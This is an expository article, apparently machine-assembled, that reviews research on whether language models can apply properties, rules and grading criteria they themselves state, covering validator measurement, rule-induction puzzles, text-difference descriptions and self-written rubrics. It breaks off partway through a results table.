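# Whether language models can apply the properties they propose

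## The question and how it is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text. People use it to produce things such as answers, definitions and grading criteria, and also to judge things, including its own output. Its judgments do not always agree with what it produces. In September 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT correctly answered "what is 7+8?" with 15, but answered "False" to the prompt "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) opens with this exchange.

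The problem is not limited to arithmetic. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues found in *RankAlign* (2025) that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, continues "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit" but answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. According to Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026), even frontier models, the most capable of their time, may give a response a high probability and then judge it incorrect.

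A property is anything an input can satisfy or fail to satisfy, such as a rule, concept, criterion or description. The question is whether a model that can state a property can also tell which inputs have it. Researchers call the model a generator when they ask it to produce something and a validator when they ask it whether a given item is correct or has a property. Some papers say evaluator, verifier, discriminator or judge instead of validator. The generator and validator are usually the same model with different prompts.

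### What the model does in each role

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

A model produces a yes-or-no verdict by the same process it uses to generate an answer. The text it is given contains a question and a proposed answer, and stops where "Yes" or "No" should follow. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out that the validator chooses among a few tokens, while the generator has to draw a whole sequence from the full vocabulary, and every step adds to the difficulty. They think this difference plausibly contributes to the common finding that models judge answers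 more reliably than they produce them.

An experimenter can simply take the word the model writes. The probabilities behind the word carry more information, since a "Yes" at 51% and a "Yes" at 99% look the same on the page. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues add up the probabilities of the different spellings of "Yes" (with and without a capital, with and without a space in front), do the same for "No", and take the logarithm of the ratio:

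validator log-odds = log [ P(Yes) / P(No) ]

Log-odds of zero mean the model gives "Yes" and "No" equal probability, and a positive number means it gives "Yes" more. If the "Yes" spellings have a total probability of 0.6 and the "No" spellings 0.3, the log-odds are log 2, or about 0.69. Ignoring all other tokens loses little, because in practice most of the probability falls on these two groups.

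In an older variant from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, sampled an answer from a model, showed it to the same model as a "proposed answer" with the options (A) True and (B) False, and measured the probability of each option. They also noted that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell whether it or someone else wrote a piece of text. So although the experimenter has the model check its own answer, the model may have nothing to mark that answer as its own.

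The generator's probabilities are harder to interpret than the validator's, because a low probability of producing an answer does not mean the model rates the answer as incorrect. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" both correctly name a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, and a good validator should approve both with near certainty. A generator cannot give both a probability near 1, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, and the everyday phrase will get most of the probability. Similarly, a generator asked to name a noble gas will produce helium far more often than oganesson, though both are among the seven correct answers.

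Rodriguez and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, correct for this by also prompting the model for an *incorrect* answer, and subtracting:

corrected score = log P(answer, when the prompt asks for a correct one) − log P(answer, when the prompt asks for an incorrect one)

A phrase that is merely common gets a high probability under both prompts, so its commonness roughly cancels out. They derive the formula for an idealised agent with coherent beliefs, and they grant that language models are not such agents. They expect the second term to be less accurate than the first, because developers put little effort into training models to answer wrongly on request.

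### Three comparisons that often run together

The literature compares producing and judging in at least three ways, and a result about one of them need not hold for the others.

A model lists fourteen lines, rhyme and iambic pentameter as properties that a Shakespearean sonnet reliably has. It then receives a thirteen-line poem and must classify the poem as a Shakespearean sonnet or not. If it answers yes, it has failed to apply the line count it listed.

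One way to measure this is to test whether a model that produces an item with a property also recognises that the item has it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked models for an example of a concept and attributes that hold for that example. Google's Gemini 2.5 offered the six-yard line at a soccer stadium, with attributes such as being clearly marked and frequently observed. When asked to judge this example, the model denied that the line was a valid example with all the listed attributes. In another test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes the right option, then answers the question and sometimes picks a different option.

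Some tests ask a model a question and then have it check the answer. For example, a model may be asked for 7+8 and then asked whether its answer is correct, or it may give Bruce Willis's real first name and later have to choose between "Walter" and "John".

The narrowest form of the question is whether a model can apply a property it has already stated, since only its use of the property is in doubt. Having a model produce an item with a named property and then judge it tests the question fairly directly. If the model judges that its own item lacks the property, it either used different standards for writing and judging or met the standard in only one of the two roles. Having a model check answers tests the question less directly. The property is just "is a correct answer to this question", the model need not have stated what makes an answer correct, and it may fail because it lacks a fact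 or makes a calculation error.

Mancoridis and Hitzig have one test that comes close to the narrow form. A model lists properties that a concept reliably has, and then answers whether the concept reliably has all of them. This still doesn't test application, because the model judges its own list and is never given a new case to classify. It could pass and still misclassify the thirteen-line poem.

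The subject matter also varies. Davidson and colleagues complain that people speak of a single gap between generating and verifying when they mean several: recalling a fact versus recognising it, solving a problem versus checking a solution, and writing well versus telling good writing from bad, which has no answer key.

### Which half was wrong

Suppose a model rewrites a sentence to be funnier and then, shown both versions, picks the original as funnier. As Li and colleagues note, the rewrite may have failed, or the model may be a poor judge of humour; the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

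Agreement is no easier to read. Take the question "What is the capital of France?" and a validator that rules on whatever answer the generator gave:

| | Validator right | Validator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator right** | Answers "Paris", then approves it: agreement | Answers "Paris", then rejects it: disagreement |
| **Generator wrong** | Answers "London", then rejects it: disagreement | Answers "London", then approves it: agreement |

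ChatGPT's 7+8 example belongs in the top right cell, and so does Gemma's olives example, at least under the botanical definition. We can place them there only because we know the correct answers from another source. An experiment that records only agreement cannot distinguish "both right" from "both wrong", or a validator that catches a mistake from one that makes a mistake.

Some numbers show how much this matters. Let the generator succeed 90% of the time, and let the validator be right 80% of the time, on good and bad items alike. Out of 100 outputs, 90 are good, and the validator approves 72 of those. It also approves 2 of the 10 bad ones. In total it approves 74%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the general relation as

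p = θ·q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

where p is the share of outputs that the validator approves, θ the share that are good, q₁ the validator's sensitivity (how often it approves a good item) and q₀ its specificity (how often it rejects a bad one).

So the generator and validator agree less often than either is right. Of the 26 outputs the validator rejects, 18 are good and 8 are bad, so the generator is right in more than two thirds of the disagreements. The validator is still useful, because 72 of the 74 outputs it approves (97%) are good, compared with 90% of all outputs.

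The approval rate alone does not determine the generator's accuracy; the validator's error rates are also needed. An approval rate of 74% would also result from a generator that is right 74% of the time with a faultless validator, or from one that is right half the time with a validator that passes every good item and 48% of the bad ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recovers the accuracy with a correction from 1978, (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), where p is the approval rate and q₀ and q₁ are the shares of bad and good items that the validator judges correctly. Here it gives 0.54 / 0.6 = 0.9, the generator's true accuracy. The correction requires a set of items that humans have labelled. The paper also shows that the uncorrected approval rate overstates the accuracy of weak generators and understates that of strong ones when the validator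 is imperfect. With the validator in this example, the change occurs at 50% accuracy, so a generator that is right only 30% of the time would have 38% of its output approved.

### Chance, and validators that say yes

A validator that tossed a coin would agree with the generator half the time on a yes-or-no test. Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account:

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

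Guessing now scores 0, perfect agreement scores 1, and anything below 0 is worse than guessing. The 74% becomes (0.74 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.48. Mancoridis and Hitzig set the baseline at 1/2 for yes-or-no verdicts and at 1/5 when the model picks one of five options. On a five-way test, the same 74% would be 0.68.

The correction accounts for luck but not for a validator that approves everything. Such a validator agrees 100% of the time and still scores a perfect 1 after correction. The tendency to answer yes or approve whatever is shown is called endorsement bias, and it is the main threat to any experiment in which the model only judges things it was supposed to get right.

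What exposes such a validator is a measure that looks at good and bad items separately. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. They argue that chance-corrected measures of agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, answer a different question, namely whether two raters label things alike, when what one wants from a judge is accuracy against the truth. J is 0 for a coin-tosser and 0 for a validator that always says yes. The table pairs three validators with the same generator, one that succeeds 90% of the time:

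| Validator | Approves good items | Rejects bad items | Agreement | Chance-corrected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 80% | 80% | 74% | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Agreeable | 96% | 25% | 94% | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Always yes | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Agreement puts them in exactly the wrong order.

The figures for the agreeable validator come from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 language models judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty school programs. Most of the validators recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. The study covers one task, and not every model fit the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback.

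J also varies with the material, so no single figure describes how good a validator a given model is. Fiedler had two models grade other models' answers to exam questions and found values between 0.40 and 0.67 in mathematics, but between 0.09 and 0.53 in biology.

Models can also lean towards no. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) reworded neutral questions about legal texts ("valid or void?") as yes-or-no questions. In English, all five models then chose the option corresponding to "no" more often, by 31% to 203%. Four of the five still leaned towards "no" when the question was "Do you disagree…?", where "no" means agreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The result does not contradict the programming study, because the models gave one-word answers about texts such as contract clauses, not verdicts on their own work. It does mean that the lean has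 to be measured for each kind of question, since a lean towards no would push agreement down instead of up.

Li and colleagues randomised which verdict counted as consistent, so a model gained nothing by approving everything. But in all ten of Mancoridis and Hitzig's yes-or-no tests, the consistent verdict is "yes", even when the question is whether something is an *invalid* example. They concede that separating endorsement bias from real consistency needs more work. However, the models they tested clearly did not approve everything. On a test of whether a model recognises its own deliberately incomplete reasoning as incomplete, the average score was −0.08, slightly worse than guessing.

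### Self-consistency and correctness

Even if a model had no bias towards answering yes, a high score would show only that it is consistent with itself. A model that always names London as the capital of France and always confirms that answer is consistent but wrong.

Training can also produce a validator that agrees with the generator but fails to tell right answers from wrong ones. Davidson and colleagues taught open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, then trained the models further on texts that gave a different answer. The generators switched to the new answer, while the validators accepted the new answer and often still accepted the old one. Testing such a model only on its own current answers would show near-perfect agreement, and the problem would appear only if the outdated answer were tested too.

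More self-consistent models may even make more errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that these models repeated more physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after adjusting for scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The finding across models is also a correlation, so it gives no reason to think that making a model less consistent would make it safer.

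## Rules inferred from examples and then applied

Rule induction means inferring a general rule from examples, and rule application means working out what that rule gives for a new input. Suppose the list [5, 8, 9] becomes 5 and [2, 7, 4] becomes 2. Both "take the smallest number" and "take the first number" fit these examples, but if [6, 1, 3] becomes 6, only "take the first number" still fits. Most people who inferred this rule could easily apply it to a fourth list. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the same is true of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The test is close to the narrow form of the question because the model writes a rule and then has to apply it to inputs it has not seen.

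They used four kinds of puzzle:

- In ACRE, some objects switch on a light and others do not. GPT-4 sees six combinations of objects and has to predict the light for four new ones.
- In MiniSCAN, commands in made-up words translate into sequences of colours. The rule is a small grammar, with fourteen examples to learn it from and ten new commands.
- In List Functions, a rule such as "remove the first element and the last two elements" turns one list of numbers into another. There are eight examples and eight new lists.
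- In MiniARC, the rule transforms a 5×5 grid of coloured cells, which the model reads as numbers. There are three examples and three new grids.

### Letting a program run the rules

Qiu and colleagues first used a symbolic interpreter, an ordinary program that follows rules mechanically, to apply the rules GPT-4 wrote. For ACRE and MiniSCAN, GPT-4 wrote its rules in a fixed format that the program could read. For the other two sets, it wrote them in English and then translated them into Python code, which the computer ran.

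The procedure, which they call iterative hypothesis refinement, is a loop:

1. GPT-4 sees the examples and proposes one or five candidate rules.
2. The interpreter runs each candidate on the examples and scores it by the share it reproduces.
3. The candidate with the highest score survives. If it reproduces every example, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise GPT-4 receives the examples that the rule got wrong, each with the input, the right output and the rule's output, and proposes new candidates. The loop runs for at most three rounds.

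The surviving rule is then applied to the new inputs. GPT-4 tended to patch its rules instead of starting over, which cannot fix a first guess that was entirely wrong. For example, when "Remove the value 2 from the input list" failed, it changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contained a 6, and otherwise 2.

Qiu and colleagues measured success in two ways. For a task τ, meaning one hidden rule with its examples and new inputs, let a(τ) be the share of new inputs with the right output. Then

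raw accuracy = the average of a(τ) over all tasks

task accuracy = the share of tasks with a(τ) = 1

If GPT-4 gets ten out of ten on one task and eight out of ten on another, its raw accuracy is 90%, but its task accuracy is 50% because it got every answer right on only one of the two tasks. Task accuracy is the better sign that a model is using the right rule, since the right rule gives the right output every time.

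In the key test, GPT-4 replaced the interpreter. It received its own final rule and a new input, without the original examples, and had to work out the output. The table compares this with running the same rules through the interpreter and with having GPT-4 answer directly from the examples, without a rule. Each cell gives raw accuracy, then task accuracy, in per cent.

| | Direct answer | Rule run by a program | Rule applied by GPT-4 |
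|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0 / 28.0 | 82.5 / 59.0 | 77.8 / 47.0 |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7 / 0.0 | 93.3 / 85.0 | 67.6 / 0.0 |
| List Functions | 65.1 / 39.6 | 71.2 / 61.2 | 65.8 / 50.0 |
| MiniARC | 33.1 / 13.8 | 18.7 / 14.6 | 10.8 / 5.4 |

GPT-4 was good at proposing rules for three of the four sets, but worse than the program at applying them on all four. On MiniSCAN, task accuracy fell from 85% when the program applied the rules to zero when GPT-4 did. Two other models of the time did even worse there, with raw accuracy falling from 29.3% to 3.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 41.2% to 4.0% for Anthropic's Claude 2.

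Applying rules poorly also makes the search for them worse. In another version of the loop, GPT-4 checked its own candidate rules and wrote the feedback without a program. Its raw accuracy on MiniSCAN was then 46.3%, lower than when it answered directly. On List Functions, however, self-checking beat direct answering, with a task accuracy of 52.0% against 39.6%.

### A MiniSCAN command worked by hand

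This example grammar has four rules. The first and third come from a sample prompt in the paper, with X standing for any phrase, and the other two are additions for illustration.

1. siun → BLUE
2. dax → RED
3. X mcneilt → X X X
4. X kiki Y → Y X (try this rule first)

The command is "siun kiki dax mcneilt". Rule 4 comes first, so the command splits at "kiki" into "siun" and "dax mcneilt", and the two halves swap places. "Dax mcneilt" becomes RED RED RED by rules 2 and 3, and "siun" becomes BLUE. The answer is RED RED RED BLUE.

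Even when the correct grammar is visible, a model can misapply it in several ways. Starting with rule 3 would repeat everything before "mcneilt" three times and give RED BLUE RED BLUE RED BLUE. Forgetting the swap would give BLUE RED RED RED. The standard prompt also asked GPT-4 for the output straight after the command, so the first colour it wrote already had to reflect the split, the swap and the translation of the words at the end of the command. Longer commands have phrases inside phrases, and each phrase needs the same steps.

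List Functions rules are usually easier to carry out. For example, removing the first element and the last two from [3, 8, 2, 5, 4] leaves [8, 2], and nothing has to be split or translated in a particular order. GPT-4's raw accuracy on List Functions fell by only about five points when it applied the rules in place of the program.

### Understanding a rule and carrying it out

Qiu and colleagues conclude that language models "fail to understand their proposed rules", but the fall from 85% to zero makes this look more clear-cut than it is. GPT-4 still translated two thirds of the MiniSCAN commands correctly using its own grammar. At that rate, if errors were independent, it would get all ten commands right in only about 2% of tasks (0.676¹⁰ ≈ 0.02). Qiu and colleagues also made all 100 MiniSCAN tasks from one published set of examples by swapping in new made-up words, so a single type of command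 that GPT-4 always got wrong would be enough to bring task accuracy to zero.

Executing a recursive grammar, in which rules apply to the results of other rules, is also hard in itself. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that they do not expect a language model to match a program, and they base their argument on the size of the gap. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people averaged about 80% accuracy on similar puzzles and the weakest participant scored about 65%. GPT-4's 67.6% would fall within that human range, although the comparison is rough because the set-ups differ.

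Models can fail to carry out much simpler rules, including rules that someone else gives them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, had to decide whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. Its instructions were to assume the answer was yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. These instructions helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences grew. It would be strange to say that the model did not understand the rule, since it could follow it on shorter sequences.

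The List Functions and MiniARC results contain some evidence that GPT-4 understood its rules. The program in those experiments ran Python code that GPT-4 had written from its own English rules. Qiu and colleagues read the code and found that it often expressed the rules faithfully. A model that turns a rule into a working program has understood what the rule requires, even if it makes mistakes when it carries out the steps itself.

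One result does favour their reading. If GPT-4 only lacked room to write out its working, asking it to think step by step should have helped. Instead, raw accuracy on MiniSCAN fell from 67.6% to 65.5%, and task accuracy on ACRE fell from 47% to 25%. However, adding one line to the prompt is a weak test, because GPT-4 was not a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

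What the model has to produce also matters. In MiniSCAN, the model has to generate a whole sequence to apply the rule. ACRE is the closest to a test of whether an input has a property, because the answer is little more than "on" or "off". Raw accuracy on ACRE fell by less than five points.

### Simple rules and short inputs

GPT-4 applied its own rules much more reliably in an experiment with simpler rules. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, used a task from research on human learning. Objects vary in size, colour and shape, and a hidden rule such as "circle or blue" determines which are "wudsy", a made-up adjective. For each of 25 sets of one to five objects, GPT-4 saw the correct labels for all earlier sets, then had to state its current rule and label the new objects in the same reply. The researchers turned the stated rules into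 code and checked whether GPT-4's labels followed from them.

Of the 112 hidden rules, 34 combine features using only "and", "or", "not" and "either but not both". For these, GPT-4's labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time. Assuming chance agreement of 1/2 because there are two possible labels, the chance-corrected agreement is 0.93. Chance agreement would be higher if most objects had the same label.

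GPT-4 mostly applied the rule it had stated, whether or not the rule was right. Only 44.1% of the final rules were correct. When the hidden rule was "circle or blue, but not both", for instance, GPT-4's final rule described circles that are either large and green or medium and yellow.

The other 78 rules depend on the rest of the set, as in "same color as another object". GPT-4's final rule was wrong for all of them. In a random sample, its labels still matched its stated rules 95.5% of the time. But only 4.4% of the rules in the sample went beyond the features of single objects, so this match does not show that GPT-4 can apply rules about relations between objects.

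This result is therefore consistent with the MiniSCAN one. To decide whether an object is a small blue circle, a model has to check three features and write one word. There are no nested phrases to interpret, and a mistake about one object does not affect the next. GPT-4 also still had the labelled examples in its prompt, whereas Qiu and colleagues had removed them.

Loo and colleagues' results hint that GPT-4 could draw on more than the rule it stated. On the 34 simpler rules, it labelled 98.7% of the later objects correctly when it gave only labels, and 93.4% when it also had to state a rule. If it had used the same rule in both cases, having to state it should not have lowered its accuracy.

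### Right answers without right rules

On MiniARC, GPT-4 got 33.1% of the new grids right by answering directly, but only 18.7% when a program applied GPT-4's best rule. Qiu and colleagues suspect that some of these puzzles are easier to solve by matching patterns than by finding a rule that can be put into words.

*MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests models on automatically generated rules for lists of digits, such as [A, B, C] → [B+C, B+C, C]. Given five examples, a model must state the rule in one question and give the output for a new list in another. With lists of three digits, GPT-4o stated the correct rule 41% of the time but gave the correct output 68% of the time. Claude 3.5 scored 44% and 79% on these lists, and 22% and 65% on lists of five digits.

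Lucky guessing is unlikely to explain why GPT-4o was more accurate on outputs than on rules, because its outputs depended on the examples about as much as its rules did. When one of three examples was corrupted, its accuracy fell from 50% to 13% on rules and from 66% to 15% on outputs. Some correct outputs could still come from partly correct rules. For example, a model that takes the first number to be B+7 when the rule is B+C will still get that number right whenever C is 7.

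The paper's explanation is that models rely on similar examples. If [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7], a model can slightly adjust that answer to get [11, 11, 7] for the new list [3, 4, 7]. The paper tested this with lists of five digits. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time when every example was within 1 of the new list in every position, and 49% of the time when every example differed by more than 1 in every position. With random examples it was right 66% of the time. Similar examples clearly help, but 49% is far too high for guesswork, so GPT-4o must also have picked up something more general.

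When GPT-4o had to state a rule and then apply it, its accuracy on new lists fell from 76% to 56%, while the share of correct rules stayed at 46%. Its outputs moved closer to the rules, as one would expect if it was following them, and became less accurate as a result.

One reason may be that a written rule leaves out details. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) reports experiments with linguistic puzzles in which one agent infers a translation rule from pairs of expressions and a second agent applies the written rule to new cases. Repeatedly refining the rule often gave worse results than asking for the answer directly. The paper's explanation is that putting an insight into words discards subtle but important details, and each revision discards more.

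In newer models, stating a rule well is still only loosely related to succeeding. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tested models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, on text games with hidden rules. Models that described the rules better also tended to play more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54 across 48 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.85 for people. According to the paper, models can also succeed by retrieving examples they have already seen.

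When a model's answer conflicts with its stated rule, the model may have tried to apply the rule and failed, or it may never have used the rule. In the second case, the answer may be better than the rule.

### Reasoning models on grid puzzles

In more recent tests, the gap between the rule a model states and the output it gives has nearly disappeared, at least when both appear in the same reply. The best evidence comes from ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". In each puzzle, the model sees a few grids before and after a transformation and has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models write both a rule and an output grid, and scored the two separately. They also checked by hand whether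 the grid followed from the rule. When the models read the puzzles as text, the grid followed from the rule in 98.1% of cases for OpenAI's o3, 94.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 92.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of the remaining errors came from finding the wrong rule. One puzzle calls for removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that encodes their colour, and removing the first two. That rule fits all the examples but gives the wrong answer for the new grid. Of o3's wrong grids, 88% came with a rule that was wrong or that, like Gemini's, fitted the examples for an unintended reason. Only 9% of them, or about 2% of all puzzles, came with the intended rule. Claude gave the intended rule with a wrong grid on about 13% of all puzzles, though some of those grids were correct but in the wrong format.

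Even when its grid was correct, o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule about 27% of the time. People did so about 7% of the time, although the graders could not classify another 19% of the human rules.

When the models saw the puzzles as images instead, all three found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid (40.0% against 29.2% for o3, and 23.5% against 5.8% for Gemini). Beger and colleagues describe this as difficulty in applying the rules. But the grids followed from the stated rules in more than 93% of cases, and between 49% and 77% of the answers contained visual errors, such as a misjudged grid size or a misplaced object. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from applying a correct rule to a misread image.

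These results are less direct than Qiu and colleagues' test in two respects. The models could run Python in the runs where Beger and colleagues checked whether rule and grid matched, so code may have partly applied the rules for them, as the symbolic interpreter did for GPT-4. Python probably had little effect on o3's accuracy on text puzzles, which was slightly higher without it (77.1% against 75.6%). The models also wrote the rule and grid together with the examples in view, so they could have found the answer first and described it afterwards. The benchmark *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) has a stricter design. It tests several uses of each rule besides producing the output grid, and includes a separate analysis of self-consistency in cases where the model has already written a correct, executable definition.

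Other work also finds that much of the difficulty is in inferring the rule. In *MatheMagic* (2025), which tests models on altered arithmetic, most models given the rule but no examples could beat a model given 512 examples but no rule. Longer reasoning does not reliably help models find rules. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one hidden exception to the rules of chess, models such as GPT-4o reached 55–65% accuracy, while their reasoning counterparts stayed below 25%.

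Reasoning models are still inconsistent across many inputs for the same rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Alibaba's open Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93.21% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. Mondorf and colleagues interpret this as a failure to apply the inferred rule consistently. Since they scored only the grids, the model could equally have inferred a rule that worked for only some of them.

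They also trained a much smaller network from scratch on the puzzles, and the results support the second explanation. The network solved all ten grids in 2% of cases with three examples per puzzle, and in 58.3% with 24. It is not a language model, but its errors came largely from having too few examples to determine the rule.

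## Criteria a model writes and then applies to many texts

The designers of the puzzles in the previous section knew the hidden rules, but in many practical uses nobody knows the right property in advance. A company may want to know what unhappy customers mention more often than happy ones, or what separates a good answer to a medical question from a bad one. Researchers have built systems in which a model proposes such properties in plain English and a model then checks each text against them.

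### Describing how two collections of texts differ

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1…". A good completion is a property that is true more often in one collection than in the other, such as "is military-related". GPT-3 could process only about 2,000 tokens at once, so each prompt contained five texts from each collection. With so few texts, coincidences are common. If three of the five texts from one collection mention dogs, "is about dogs" looks like a good description even if the rest of that collection has nothing to do with dogs.

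The system therefore collected 60 proposals from many small samples and had a separate question-answering model, UnifiedQA, verify them. UnifiedQA received one text from each collection and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" It then answered the same question with the two texts swapped. For a text x₁ from group 1 and a text x₀ from group 0,

score = ½ [V(x₁, x₀) − V(x₀, x₁) + 1]

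where V is 1 if the verifier answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no". If x₁ really is more positive, a good verifier answers "yes" and then "no", which gives a score of 1. A verifier that always answers "yes" gives every proposal ½, so endorsement bias cannot move a bad proposal up the ranking. The system averaged the score over 400 random pairs and kept the five best proposals.

Zhong and colleagues tested several versions on 54 datasets for which people had already described the difference. Some versions were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of the task. The researchers rated how close the best of the five proposals came to a human description, without knowing which version had produced the proposals.

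| Proposer | Verifier | Datasets with a close description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie, not fine-tuned | no | 4 of 54 (7%) |
| GPT-3 Curie, not fine-tuned | yes | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| GPT-3 Curie, fine-tuned | yes | 33 of 54 (61%) |
| GPT-3 Davinci (larger), fine-tuned | yes | 41 of 54 (76%) |

Verification alone quadrupled the number of successes, and fine-tuning the proposer nearly doubled it again. Zhong and colleagues did not systematically test whether the verifier still helps once the proposer is fine-tuned, so the table does not show how much the verifier contributed to the results in the last two rows. They did notice that the fine-tuned proposer sometimes produced completely unrelated proposals, which the verifier helped remove.

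Some of the system's descriptions were more accurate than what researchers believed about the data. Many researchers had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models recognise subjective writing, but the system correctly described it as a contrast between film reviews and plot summaries.

In a follow-up, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user state what kind of difference matters. For example, a doctor comparing the side effects of two drugs might have one collection of patient reports for each. The system might propose that patients on drug A more often "mention feelings of paranoia". The validity score of a proposal h is

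V(h) = average of T(h, x) over texts x in A − average of T(h, x) over texts x in B

where T(h, x) runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how certain it is that h is true of the text x, averaged over three human raters. If 60% of the reports on drug A clearly mention paranoia and 20% of those on drug B do, the validity score is 0.4. A score of 0 means that there is no difference.

Paying people to rate every text for every proposal would cost too much, so the researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5, an open model from Google, to imitate the human raters and used its answers to estimate the score. GPT-3 proposed 60 hypotheses, and the system discarded any with a p-value above 0.001. If all 60 were worthless, an average of 0.06 would pass by chance. Stating the goal led GPT-3 to produce relevant proposals 31% more often on real problems, and the system to find the right answer 12% more often on artificial problems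 with a known solution.

In both systems, one model proposed the properties and a different model checked them. When UnifiedQA or Flan-T5 rejected a proposal, it was probably because GPT-3 had generalised from a handful of texts. GPT-3 might have rejected it too if it had checked more texts. These systems therefore show why proposed properties need checking, but do not measure whether a model contradicts itself.

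In one small experiment in the 2023 paper, a single model, Flan-T5, both proposed several descriptions of small groups of texts and scored them. The researchers then trained it on the descriptions it had scored highest. This made it better at describing such groups, so its scores must have contained some useful information about which descriptions were good.

### How validator errors shrink a difference

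A validator that makes mistakes usually makes two collections look more alike than they are. Suppose a property is true of a share a of the texts in collection A and a share b of those in B. Let s be the validator's sensitivity, or true-positive rate, and f its false-positive rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. Fiedler's formula for the approval rate then gives

measured share in A = s·a + f·(1 − a) = f + (s − f)·a

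measured share in B = s·b + f·(1 − b) = f + (s − f)·b

measured difference = (s − f)·(a − b)

The measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (s − f), because the false positives common to both collections cancel out. For example, if the true shares are 60% in A and 20% in B, with s = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the measured shares are 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.60 in A and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.40 in B. The measured difference is therefore 20 percentage points, when the true difference is 40.

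The factor (s − f) is Youden's J. It is zero for a validator that always says yes, so every difference disappears. A moderately noisy validator shrinks the difference, so it takes more texts to establish. In the example, reaching the same level of statistical significance takes almost five times as many texts as it would with a perfect validator.

Noise can also change which property ranks first, because the factor varies between properties. Suppose sarcasm really differs by 40 points between two collections, but the validator is bad at recognising it and has s − f = 0.2. The measured difference is 8 points. If mentions of a price differ by only 15 points but are easy to recognise, with s − f = 0.9, the measured difference is 13.5 points, so the system would rank prices above sarcasm.

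The formula assumes that the validator has the same error rates in both collections. If it wrongly labels 30% of tweets and 10% of news reports as sarcastic, it will report a difference of 20 points even when neither collection contains sarcasm. A strict significance threshold does not help, because the false difference becomes more significant as the number of texts grows. Checking some texts from each collection by hand would expose the problem. If the error rates are equal, dividing the measured difference by (s − f) gives the true difference.

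### Rubrics that models write for themselves

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading a response, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". Developers use rubrics to compare models and to reward good responses during training. Experts write good rubrics but take a long time to do it, so developers often have the model that grades the responses write its own.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models judge responses using rubrics they write themselves. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, and people had already judged which response in each pair was better. The researchers chose hard pairs, including many in which the worse response is much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Annotators also wrote a rubric for each instruction, usually with four to six yes-or-no criteria, without seeing the responses. Each model then judged the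 pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each model picked the better response.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
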